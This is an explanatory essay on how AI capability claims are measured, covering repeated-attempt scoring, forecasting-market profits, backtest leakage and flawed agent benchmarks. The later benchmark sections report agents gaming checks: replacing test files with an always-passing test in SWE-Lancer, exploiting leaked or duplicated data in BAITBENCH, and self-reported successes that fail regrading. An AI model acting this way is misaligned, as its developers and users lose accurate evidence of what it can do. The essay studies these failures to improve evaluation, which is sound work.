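A system with a 90% success rate could score nearly 100% if one success in ten attempts is enough, or 35% if all ten must succeed. The higher figure is the right one for a mathematician who wants a proof and has software that can check it. The lower one is more relevant to a company whose agent pays ten invoices a day, if even one wrong payment is unacceptable.

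The chance of at least one success is only useful if there is a way to recognise the success. Some benchmarks count a problem as solved if any of ten answers is correct. The scorer uses the answer key to find the correct one, but a user without the key has ten answers and no way to pick between them. A fair test requires the system to choose one answer and scores only that one.

The checker also has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If one answer in ten is correct, out of 1,000 answers the checker passes 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, it passes 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Running the system more times doesn't lower that percentage, because it produces more wrong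 answers along with more correct ones.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) applies the rule well. In October 2026 its organisers gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system got one attempt at each problem, with no further interaction, and about 30 expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. A system could still draft several proofs and compare them before submitting one. One of the systems, ProofCouncil, used five models. Any selection it made came before the grading, so it deserves credit for choosing well.

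Ten problems are too few to rank the systems precisely. If five equally good systems each had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, the top scorer would solve nearly seven on average.

#### Being right every time

Repeated tries at the same problem are seldom independent. Suppose a system always solves 90% of the problems on a test and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 90%, and so are its chances of solving a randomly chosen problem at least once in ten tries and of solving it all ten times. Most systems fall between this and complete independence, so testers have to measure consistency directly instead of calculating it from a single-try score.

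Suppose a model answers 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes are random, it will answer only 82% of the questions correctly ten times in a row. If it always fails on the same questions, that figure will still be 98%. Testers can tell which is closer to the truth by asking each question several times, preferably with small changes in wording.

A company can correct most random mistakes by asking the model three times and taking the majority answer, which would be right 99.9% of the time in this example. A majority vote does not help with questions the model always gets wrong, so the company would have to give those to someone else. People also make careless mistakes on easy questions, so a comparison with people should ask them the same repeated questions.

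### Two searches with outside checks

An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank is the number of independent solutions it has in whole numbers or fractions. Mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. Suppose an AI system searches millions of curves and reports one with 20 independent solutions.

The winner's curse doesn't affect this result, however many curves the system rejected, because the result can be checked exactly. A test score is a noisy estimate of ability, but a curve with 20 independent solutions has a rank of at least 20, and mathematicians can verify the solutions with a standard calculation.

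If the AI system used a search technique that mathematicians had already published, we can judge how much credit it deserves by comparing it with a conventional program that uses the same technique and the same amount of computing power. If that program also reached 20, the AI system's curve would be just as valid, but the system would deserve little credit for it.

Protein design is a harder case because checking a design requires a laboratory experiment. Suppose a general-purpose AI model designs proteins to attach to several target molecules, and 10% of the designs do so in laboratory tests.

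A 10% success rate would be far too low for an agent that pays invoices, but it can be very useful to a laboratory that can test many designs. If the designs succeeded independently, a batch of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one that binds. That estimate is too optimistic if most of the successes were on one or two easy targets, so the rate for each target matters more than the overall rate. Laboratory measurements are also noisy, so researchers who pick the protein that appears to bind most strongly should expect a weaker result when they measure it again.

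The general-purpose model may also have had help, for instance from specialised biology software that chose which designs to test. To find out what the model contributed, researchers would have to run the specialised software alone, test the same number of its designs on the same targets, and compare the success rates. If the software alone also reached 10%, the result would not be evidence that the general-purpose model had improved the designs.

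## Trading profit without better forecasts

Suppose a trader can buy YES at 46 cents and NO at 51 cents on the same event. The pair costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens, so the trader makes 3 cents without predicting the outcome. This is arbitrage, or profit from inconsistent prices.

Traders can make money in several ways that need little or no foresight, and an AI system can use all of them, so trading profit alone doesn't show that a system forecasts well. Profit looks like an unusually good test because a system that merely agrees with the market price has no reason to trade and earns nothing.

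### Arbitrage on Polymarket

YES at 46 cents and NO at 51 would be hard to find together on a single exchange. On Polymarket, selling YES at 46 cents is the same as buying NO at 54, so the exchange would immediately match that seller with anyone offering NO at 51. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) checked a week of Polymarket's order data and found that the YES and NO sides mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated glitches.

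A price gap between two exchanges is more likely, but fees and differences in settlement rules can eliminate the profit. Under the formula Kalshi used until at least April 2025, the fee for accepting an offer at 46 cents was about 1.7 cents, more than half of the 3-cent profit.

Arbitrage is also possible when an event has several outcomes. If YES contracts on the only three candidates in an election cost 40, 35 and 22 cents, a trader can buy all three for 97 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar. If the prices add up to more than a dollar, the trader can buy NO on every candidate instead.

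In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched 86 million Polymarket bids for arbitrage trades, in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that traders made $39.6 million from these trades, about $10.6 million from trading YES and NO on a single question and $29 million from trading sets of outcomes. The most successful account made $2.01 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction.

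Gebele and colleagues found only $291,424 for the same period. They left out YES-and-NO pairs and counted only trades that visibly locked in a profit. To qualify, a trader had to complete a full set within ten minutes, or buy NO contracts and within about ten seconds use a Polymarket facility that converts certain bundles of them into cash and YES contracts.

Saguillo and colleagues, by contrast, treated purchases up to about an hour apart as one trade. Suppose someone buys YES at 46 cents and half an hour later buys NO at 51. Buying NO at 51 is equivalent to selling YES at 49, so the trader has made a successful bet that the price would rise. If the price had fallen, the pair would have cost more than a dollar and would not have counted as arbitrage. The $40 million therefore probably includes many risky bets that happened to win, while the $291,424 leaves out some real arbitrage.

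Traders need speed to profit from some of these gaps and patience for others. Of 624 gaps that Gebele and colleagues timed in spring 2026, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others were on the YES side, where the median was 16 seconds. A gap can stay open because the profit is too small to be worth the wait. Earning 1 cent on 99 cents tied up for six months returns about 2% a year. Competition has also reduced profits. The median gain from using Polymarket's conversion facility fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026.

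A short program that adds up prices can find most arbitrage, so an AI system that does the same deserves no credit for forecasting. Finding logical links between differently worded markets takes more understanding. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for such links among markets on the 2024 US election. After automatic checks, they reviewed 374 pairs by hand and found only 13 were linked. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs, a tiny part of the total arbitrage profit.

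### Offers, news and long shots

Every trade has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. A maker who offers to buy YES at 48 cents and sell it at 52 earns 4 cents if takers accept both offers.

Makers risk trading with takers who know more than they do. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The YES price fell from about 70 cents to 30 as members of a student fraternity who had heard about the family's plans bought NO. They had good information but needed no forecasting skill. A bot that reads a court ruling a few seconds before everyone else makes money in much the same way.

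Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that makers earned an average of 1.9 cents per contract in markets about a particular person or company. Makers won on 63% of contracts, gaining 16 cents when they won and losing 23 cents when they lost. Their profit came from takers who paid too much for YES in markets that mostly settled as NO. A maker can earn this profit without forecasting any single event better than the market.

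Traders also overpay for long shots, which are contracts on unlikely outcomes. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that people who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At such low prices, a small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss. A 5-cent contract that pays off 3% of the time loses 40% on average, while a 95-cent contract that pays off 98% of the time gains about 3%.

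Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more gained an average of 2.6%. A bot can follow this rule without forecasting any event. The return on a single contract had a standard deviation of 33%, though, so it would take about 640 independent contracts for an average gain of 2.6% to be two standard errors above zero.

The bias may not last or apply everywhere. It was weaker in the 2025 data than in the 2024 data. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Polymarket, but *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that the result there depends on how researchers average returns. Buyers of long shots lost money when every market or every dollar counted equally, but made money when the researchers grouped related contracts into events and gave each event equal weight.

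### How much to bet

Two traders with identical forecasts can end up with very different amounts of money, because they bet different amounts. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes a trader's money grow fastest in the long run, provided that the trader's probabilities are right. For a contract that costs q and pays a dollar with probability p, the share of the trader's money to stake is

f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

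The formula comes from maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. A win multiplies the trader's money by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks it has a 70% chance of paying off. The Kelly stake is 0.10/0.40, or 25% of the trader's money. If the true chance is 65%, the contract is still underpriced, but repeatedly staking 25% on such bets would produce no long-run growth. A quarter of the Kelly stake would produce growth of about 0.4% per bet. Many traders therefore bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake, in case their forecasts are overconfident.

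A forecaster can also make money while being less accurate than the market. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 60% whose contract sells for 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the price is, but still gains 10 cents on average by buying the contract. In another of their examples, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market bets on a three-way event using the Kelly rule and loses 28% of the stake on average.

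### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the trading rule matters. Their AI agent, Raven-Agent, had traded on Polymarket with real money, and they had a record of 59 decisions to open a position. They replayed this record under five trading rules, with the same markets, prices and forecasts. For markets that had not yet settled, they used the latest price.

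| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that the agent thought was too cheap | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| Same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10, but only if the gap was over five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
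| Same 42 trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

The checks rejected trades if, for example, the market data was old, the agent had little confidence in its forecast, or too much money was already riding on one event. The last rule then staked

¼ × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) × available money

with limits for each market and each round of trading.

One of the trading rules made $131 even though the forecasts it used were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and even the forecasts behind the 42 selected trades scored 0.258. Betting more where the agent disagreed more with the market increased the loss from 10.7% to 55.5%, which suggests that the forecasts were least reliable where they differed most from the price.

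Long-shot bias could explain that profit. All seven open positions that Wang and colleagues display are on the NO side. According to notes from one of the agent's runs, it preferred markets whose prices showed "longshot-bias-style features", and all three of its recommendations in that run were to buy NO. The Kelly formula also produces larger stakes on expensive contracts. If the forecast is ten points above the price, the full Kelly stake is 12.5% of the trader's money for a 20-cent contract and 50% for an 80-cent one. So the winning rule tended to put the most money on expensive contracts, which have been slightly underpriced, at least on Kalshi.

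However, seven positions are only a snapshot, and long-shot bias could not explain a profit on one of the three recommendations. The agent recommended buying NO on crude oil reaching $100, but NO cost only 34.6 cents, which implies that NO was the less likely outcome. A general tendency to overpay for YES could explain a profit on that trade.

Wang and colleagues have released their code, so another replay could help show whether the agent's forecasts produced the profit. It would use the same 42 markets and Kelly formula but replace the forecasts with the market price, corrected for the bias in earlier markets. If this rule also returned about 16%, the agent's forecasts would not be needed to explain the profit.

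The profit is also uncertain. The intervals treat the trades as independent, although some may depend on related events, such as moves in the oil price. Wang and colleagues also combined the 42 trades with 90 from an earlier version of the agent. At $10 per trade, the 132 trades returned 5.9% (interval −4.5% to 16.1%).

### Prediction Arena

A trading loss can be as misleading about forecasting skill as a profit. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between 12 January and 9 March 2026. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. For the last four weeks the models also traded on Polymarket, where their average return was −1.1%.

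Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −22.6% on Kalshi for those four weeks. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which imply that the accounts lost an average of 13.8% by 14 February and then about 12% of what was left. Even so, the models clearly did much worse on Kalshi.

The six models faced different conditions on the two exchanges. On Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather. On Polymarket they could search the whole exchange, and they traded less. One model made no trades on Polymarket and finished first with a return of 0%. A model that made no trades would also have finished first on Kalshi, where all six lost money.

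The models could not post offers, so they always traded as takers. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues analysed, takers lost an average of 31.5% per contract and makers 9.6%. These averages give every contract equal weight, so they aren't directly comparable with the return on an account. But they suggest that a taker with no insight would have lost money too. A fairer baseline than 0% would be the return of a program that accepts random offers from the same list, with the same stakes and number of trades. If that program lost 25%, a model that lost 16% would have shown some skill.

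Win rates are no better as a measure of forecasting skill. Grok 4.20, an xAI model, won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket, the highest rate in the study, but still lost 1.85%. Someone who buys contracts at 80 cents each, with a $1 payout for each win, and wins 71.4% of the time loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract.

### From $35 to $2 million

The best-known profit claim comes from Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, identifies the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen and puts the amount at roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal, who led an investment in Preseen, adds that the trading happened before the company existed.

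Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for it. Alexander suggests that AIs have an advantage because they can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one good opportunity.

Both explanations describe finding badly priced contracts quickly. Spotting some of those contracts may have required good forecasting, but a bot could also have made money without it by betting against long shots, posting offers, reacting first to news or exploiting contradictory prices. Neither Alexander nor Agarwal gives trading records, so it is unclear which markets the money came from, how many bets it took, whether the $35 was the only deposit, or how much Summer decided himself.

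Any particular trader is unlikely to turn $35 into $2 million by luck alone. If prices are fair and there are no fees, no betting scheme can give a trader more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing so, or about 1 in 57,000. But Summer became known because he succeeded, and many others may have tried and failed.

Luck could also have produced only the early gains. At fair prices, a trader has up to a 1 in 100 chance of turning $35 into $3,500. After that, an advantage that makes the money grow by 2% per bet would turn it into $2 million in about 320 bets. The story is therefore reasonable evidence that Summer had some advantage over other traders, but weak evidence that the advantage was better forecasting. Preseen's tournament results, including first place among 164 entrants in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament, are more relevant to forecasting skill.

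Another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Such a portfolio bets on some shares and against others, so that general market movements roughly cancel out. The natural benchmark is therefore interest on cash, which also carries no market risk. Alexander doesn't say how long the portfolio had been running or how much its returns varied. If they typically varied by 20 percentage points a year, a portfolio chosen without skill would beat its benchmark by at least 25 points in about one year out of ten. FutureSearch also claimed similar success on Kalshi and Polymarket. Published results supporting that claim would make luck a less likely explanation.

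### Separating forecasting from trading

Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a harder and more meaningful test of forecasting than accuracy alone, because a trader has to be right where the crowd is wrong. Live trading also avoids the leakage that Paleka and colleagues describe in tests on past events. But in the replay by Wang and colleagues, the same forecasts produced results ranging from a large loss to a sizable profit, so we can't judge the forecasts by profit alone.

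One solution is to put every system's forecasts through the same betting rule. Gu and colleagues prove that certain rules turn an advantage in accuracy into an expected profit, as long as trading costs are small enough. (One of them works at Kalshi's research arm.) For a yes-or-no contract, the rule that matches the Brier score is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q the price, or to sell if the number is negative. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the profit before costs is

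2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the market's squared error minus the system's. The last term is the squared gap between the system's forecast and the market price, and it explains how an inaccurate forecaster can profit. In the example of the forecaster who says 90%, the three terms average 0.25, 0.33 and 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.25 − 0.33 + 0.16, or 8 cents. Over many questions, this rule makes money exactly when the system's forecasts would get a positive weight in a combination with the price. Testers should also run the rule with the price corrected for known biases as the forecast, since that would make money too if the biases persisted.

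The fixed rule measures the forecasts but doesn't explain what a system earned from its real trades. For that, testers can first set aside the profit from arbitrage and then divide the result of every other contract into three parts:

profit before fees = (y − c) + (c − m) + (m − price paid)

Suppose a bot buys NO at 88 cents when the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is 89 cents. Similar contracts at that price have paid off 91% of the time. NO wins and the contract pays $1, so the bot makes 12 cents. Of that, 1 cent comes from buying below the midpoint, 2 cents from the known tendency of such contracts to pay off more often than their price implies, and 9 cents from the outcome. A bot with no insight would also gain those 9 cents on 91% of such trades, but it would lose 91 cents on the other 9%, so its gain from outcomes would average zero.

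An invented bot's profit for a year might then look like this:

| Source | Profit |
|---|---|
| Arbitrage | $2,500 |
| Better prices than the midpoint | $3,000 |
| Known biases | $3,500 |
| Remainder: forecasting, speed and luck | $2,000 |
| Fees | −$1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 |

If the standard error of the remainder is $1,500, its 95% interval runs from about −$1,000 to $5,000, so the bot hasn't yet shown that it can forecast. Testers can estimate the effect of speed by recalculating the profit using the prices ten minutes after each trade, and the effect of bet sizing by recalculating it with equal stakes.

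An investor might reasonably be happy with the whole $10,000 if the biases and price gaps are likely to last. A shipping company that wants forecasts of port strikes should look only at the remainder, minus whatever came from speed.

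## Points that come from how a test is built

The shipping company could wait a year to find out how well its system forecasts port strikes. Or it could have the system forecast the past year's strikes as if they hadn't happened yet, and get a score the same day. Researchers rely on this method, called backtesting, because live tests are slow. It works only if no information about the outcomes reaches the system. When some does, it is called leakage, and it can improve almost any system's score.

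Tests of agents have another weakness. Some of the programs that grade them have given full marks to agents that did nothing.

### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question can be graded because she died in 2022. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question can already be graded, the answer must be No.

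Because a backtest uses only questions that have already resolved, a question's inclusion can reveal that the answer is Yes. For example, the question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if a war happens, so if it appears in a 2024 backtest, the answer must be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early like this. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when the questions had resolved.

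These percentages are small, but many of the leads that developers announce are small too. A system that normally has a Brier score of 0.20 would improve its score by 0.0076 if it used this trick to get 3.8% of the questions exactly right. That is about four times the 0.0018 lead on which the 2024 "superhuman" claim was based. People who answered while the questions were open could not have used the trick.

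Some researchers generate test questions from old news articles. This can give away the answers, because news outlets mostly report things that happened, often in great detail. One generated question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand. Weak classifiers, which are simple programs that exploit patterns in the questions, correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset. A forecasting system that gets 85% right should therefore get credit for beating such a classifier by about five points, rather than for beating a coin flip by 35.

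Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if testers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. In 2025, testers could use "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2024?" but not the same question with a 2036 deadline.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems search for news. In a backtest, developers usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date, but these filters are unreliable. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and an old article may have new headlines beside it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

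Search results limited to old pages can still hint at later events, because search engines rank those pages using newer information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events caused this ranking, but they can't prove it.

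In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much a score can improve when searches leak later information. In September 2026 they chose 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, and every two days they saved what four commercial search services returned. Models could later forecast from these saved results, which could not contain anything from after the day of the search. Once the questions had settled, they repeated searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on, and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the new results.

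| Search results given to the model | Questions whose answer the results nearly stated | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

An AI judge decided which results revealed the answer. The 10% for the saved results comes mostly from false alarms and facts that were already public. Serper's improvement over the saved results was not statistically significant, but the other two improvements were.

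With Exa's filtered results, the model appeared to forecast far better than the market. Its error was less than half that of market prices, which scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions. But when Tao and colleagues gave five models the saved results for the full set, all five did worse than the market, scoring between 0.208 and 0.244. Without search results, all five did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

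A developer who tested a new system with Exa's filter could truthfully report that it had beaten the market. The right baseline to use instead would be an ordinary model with the same filtered search. By that comparison, a new system that scored 0.10 would have lost to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers chose for its speed and low cost.

Leakage may be less severe on other kinds of questions. These questions closed within two weeks, and many were about sports, where a single page with the final score gives the answer. This may partly explain why 17% to 27% of the filtered results contained later information, compared with the 1.65% that the AIA Forecaster's developers estimated for their searches.

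### What a model may remember

A model without search may still have read about the outcome during training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and researchers often treat events after that date as safe to ask about. Paleka and colleagues warn that the date is meant to show users when the model's answers become unreliable, and may not cover every stage of training.

One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and said it didn't know about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on 15 November. It could have guessed this, because news reports in October had discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit on what it could know, as long as the developer doesn't later update the model or its standing instructions.

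Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the human crowd, on the earlier half of the questions. A model's knowledge of the world gradually goes out of date after its cutoff, which causes the same decline in accuracy that the check treats as a sign of leakage.

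Adding more questions doesn't show whether leakage improved a model's score. A model that scores 0.14 on events before its cutoff might have scored 0.14 without leakage, or it might have scored 0.18. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in either case, so researchers need other information to tell which is true.

One option is to look closely at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. Another is to compare the model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. In an invented example, the Brier scores might look like this:

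| Model | Events before the first model's cutoff | Events after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under suspicion | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

Leakage can't explain the clean model's change of 0.02, so the researchers subtract that 0.02 from the other model's change of 0.06. The remaining 0.04 is the estimated leakage, and the adjusted score on the earlier events is 0.14 + 0.04, or 0.18.

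This calculation assumes that, without leakage, the two models' accuracy would fade at the same rate. A weak model may know so little about recent events that it has little accuracy to lose, which makes the other model's normal decline look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one Qwen model when they used GPT-5, the better match, as the clean model, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

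Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a forecast a lot. Suppose a model without leaked information would give 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a half-remembered article moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². The reduction is largest for surprising events, because a forecast made without the leak would have had a large error.

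Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by training two copies of one model on news-style articles about forecasting questions, with the outcomes included for one copy and left out for the other. One article with the outcome improved the score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

The jump at the cutoff correctly showed which copy had seen the outcomes. But the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the outcomes in the articles were No, so that copy also leaned towards No on later questions, which worsened its scores after the cutoff. A jump is therefore better evidence that leakage occurred than of how much to subtract for it.

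Zhang and Stadie found one significant jump in commercial models, of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. It depends on only 60 questions from before that date, and it was not significant in a comparison with other companies' models. There were no significant effects in the other models, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05, ten times the AIA Forecaster's improvement on the market price.

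### Passing a test by doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for a good agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the grading program passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

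Flaws in how a test is built can raise or lower scores. In the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points.

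Zhu and colleagues' best-known example is τ-bench, where an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and a simulated customer makes requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses. The grading program compares the final database with the correct one, which for these requests is the original database. An agent that never replies to the customer also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

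A null agent, which does nothing, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that replied to every request by printing the whole database did slightly better than the null agent, with 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks only required particular text somewhere in the reply.

The null agent also does the same thing every time, so it still scores 38% if the benchmark requires an agent to succeed on all ten tries, while a real agent that sometimes makes mistakes falls further behind.

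The GPT-4o agent's 35% could still include real successes. The agent may have rebooked some flights correctly and lost points elsewhere by allowing changes it should have refused. Testers could identify real successes by pairing each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that a null agent would score zero.

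#### What later versions corrected

Researchers have since corrected many errors in τ-bench. *τ²-Bench* (2025), its successor, added separate checks on what the agent did and what it told the customer. *SABER* (2025) describes a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, which fixes problems such as contradictory booking policies and an instruction to "pay with the credit card" when the customer had several. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the original 50 airline tasks as having known problems, and HAL also offers a cleaned set of the other 26.

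*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The paper criticizes some of these changes for settling individual tasks without changing the ambiguous airline policy. Two tasks now have opposite correct answers under the same clause because the customers' instructions differ.

These corrections may not have removed the do-nothing problem. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that the main score for most tasks still leaves out the extra checks on actions and replies. An agent that does nothing could therefore still pass a task in which the database should stay the same.

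Repairs to a test can also show that agents were better than their scores suggested. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. On one programming task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. But on another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old grading program lacked the correct answer and accepted wrong ones.

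### Shortcuts that agents can refuse

A null agent's score shows how many points a test gives away, but not how often real agents take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures this with three data-analysis tasks that have deliberate flaws. The agent gets a table of training data and a public test set, and writes a program that predicts a value for each row. It can check its score on the public test any number of times. The researchers then run the program on a hidden test set without the flaw.

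In one task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's earlier values instead of learning a general rule. In another, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so an honest program can't reliably get more than half of them right.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks. AI judges concluded that the final program relied on a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. On the first two tasks, every flagged program did worse on the hidden test, and the typical drop was more than 80 times that of the other programs. The judges could see the hidden scores, though, so these drops don't independently confirm their verdicts.

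The agents were told to get the best public score, so taking the shortcut was arguably what the researchers had asked for. In half of the runs, the researchers added a warning against relying on leaked or duplicated data, but this only reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Whether or not an agent was following instructions, the hidden score is a better measure of what its program can do.

### Auditing individual passes

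Most benchmarks don't come with a second, unflawed test. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, instead audit the passes that a benchmark has already recorded. They make four checks:

1. They run the benchmark's grading program again on the saved output.
2. They trace the values in the answer to see whether the agent calculated them, read them somewhere or apparently made them up.
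3. They compare the agent's own report of success with the new grade.
4. They repeat the task five times to see whether the result changes between pass, partial credit and fail.

Five agents had 84 recorded passes on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Only 19 of those passes (22.6%) survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, with a partly different set of agents, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) survived.

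The agents may still have earned the rest. The fourth check is hard to pass, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five independent runs in a row only 33% of the time. The third check measures honesty more than ability, and some passes failed the first check only because the researchers could not rerun the grading program.

But the audit can miss answers that an agent didn't work out itself. To test the second check, Sediqin and colleagues planted the correct answer in saved runs. The check flagged 36 of 38 cases where the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 where the agent's code appeared to have produced it.

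The separate checks are therefore more informative than the overall survival rate. On Agents' Last Exam, 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes failed the second check, compared with 3 of Claude Opus 5's 20. On Terminal-Bench, the main problem was inconsistency, with 68 of the 180 passes failing the fourth check. A single recorded pass is partly due to luck, as is the best of several runs.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

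SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024, after experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems for clear instructions and fair tests. The agent has to fix the code without seeing the tests used to check whether the fix works. AI companies used the benchmark as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests reject correct solutions. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentions that name. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

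The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements might therefore score only about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

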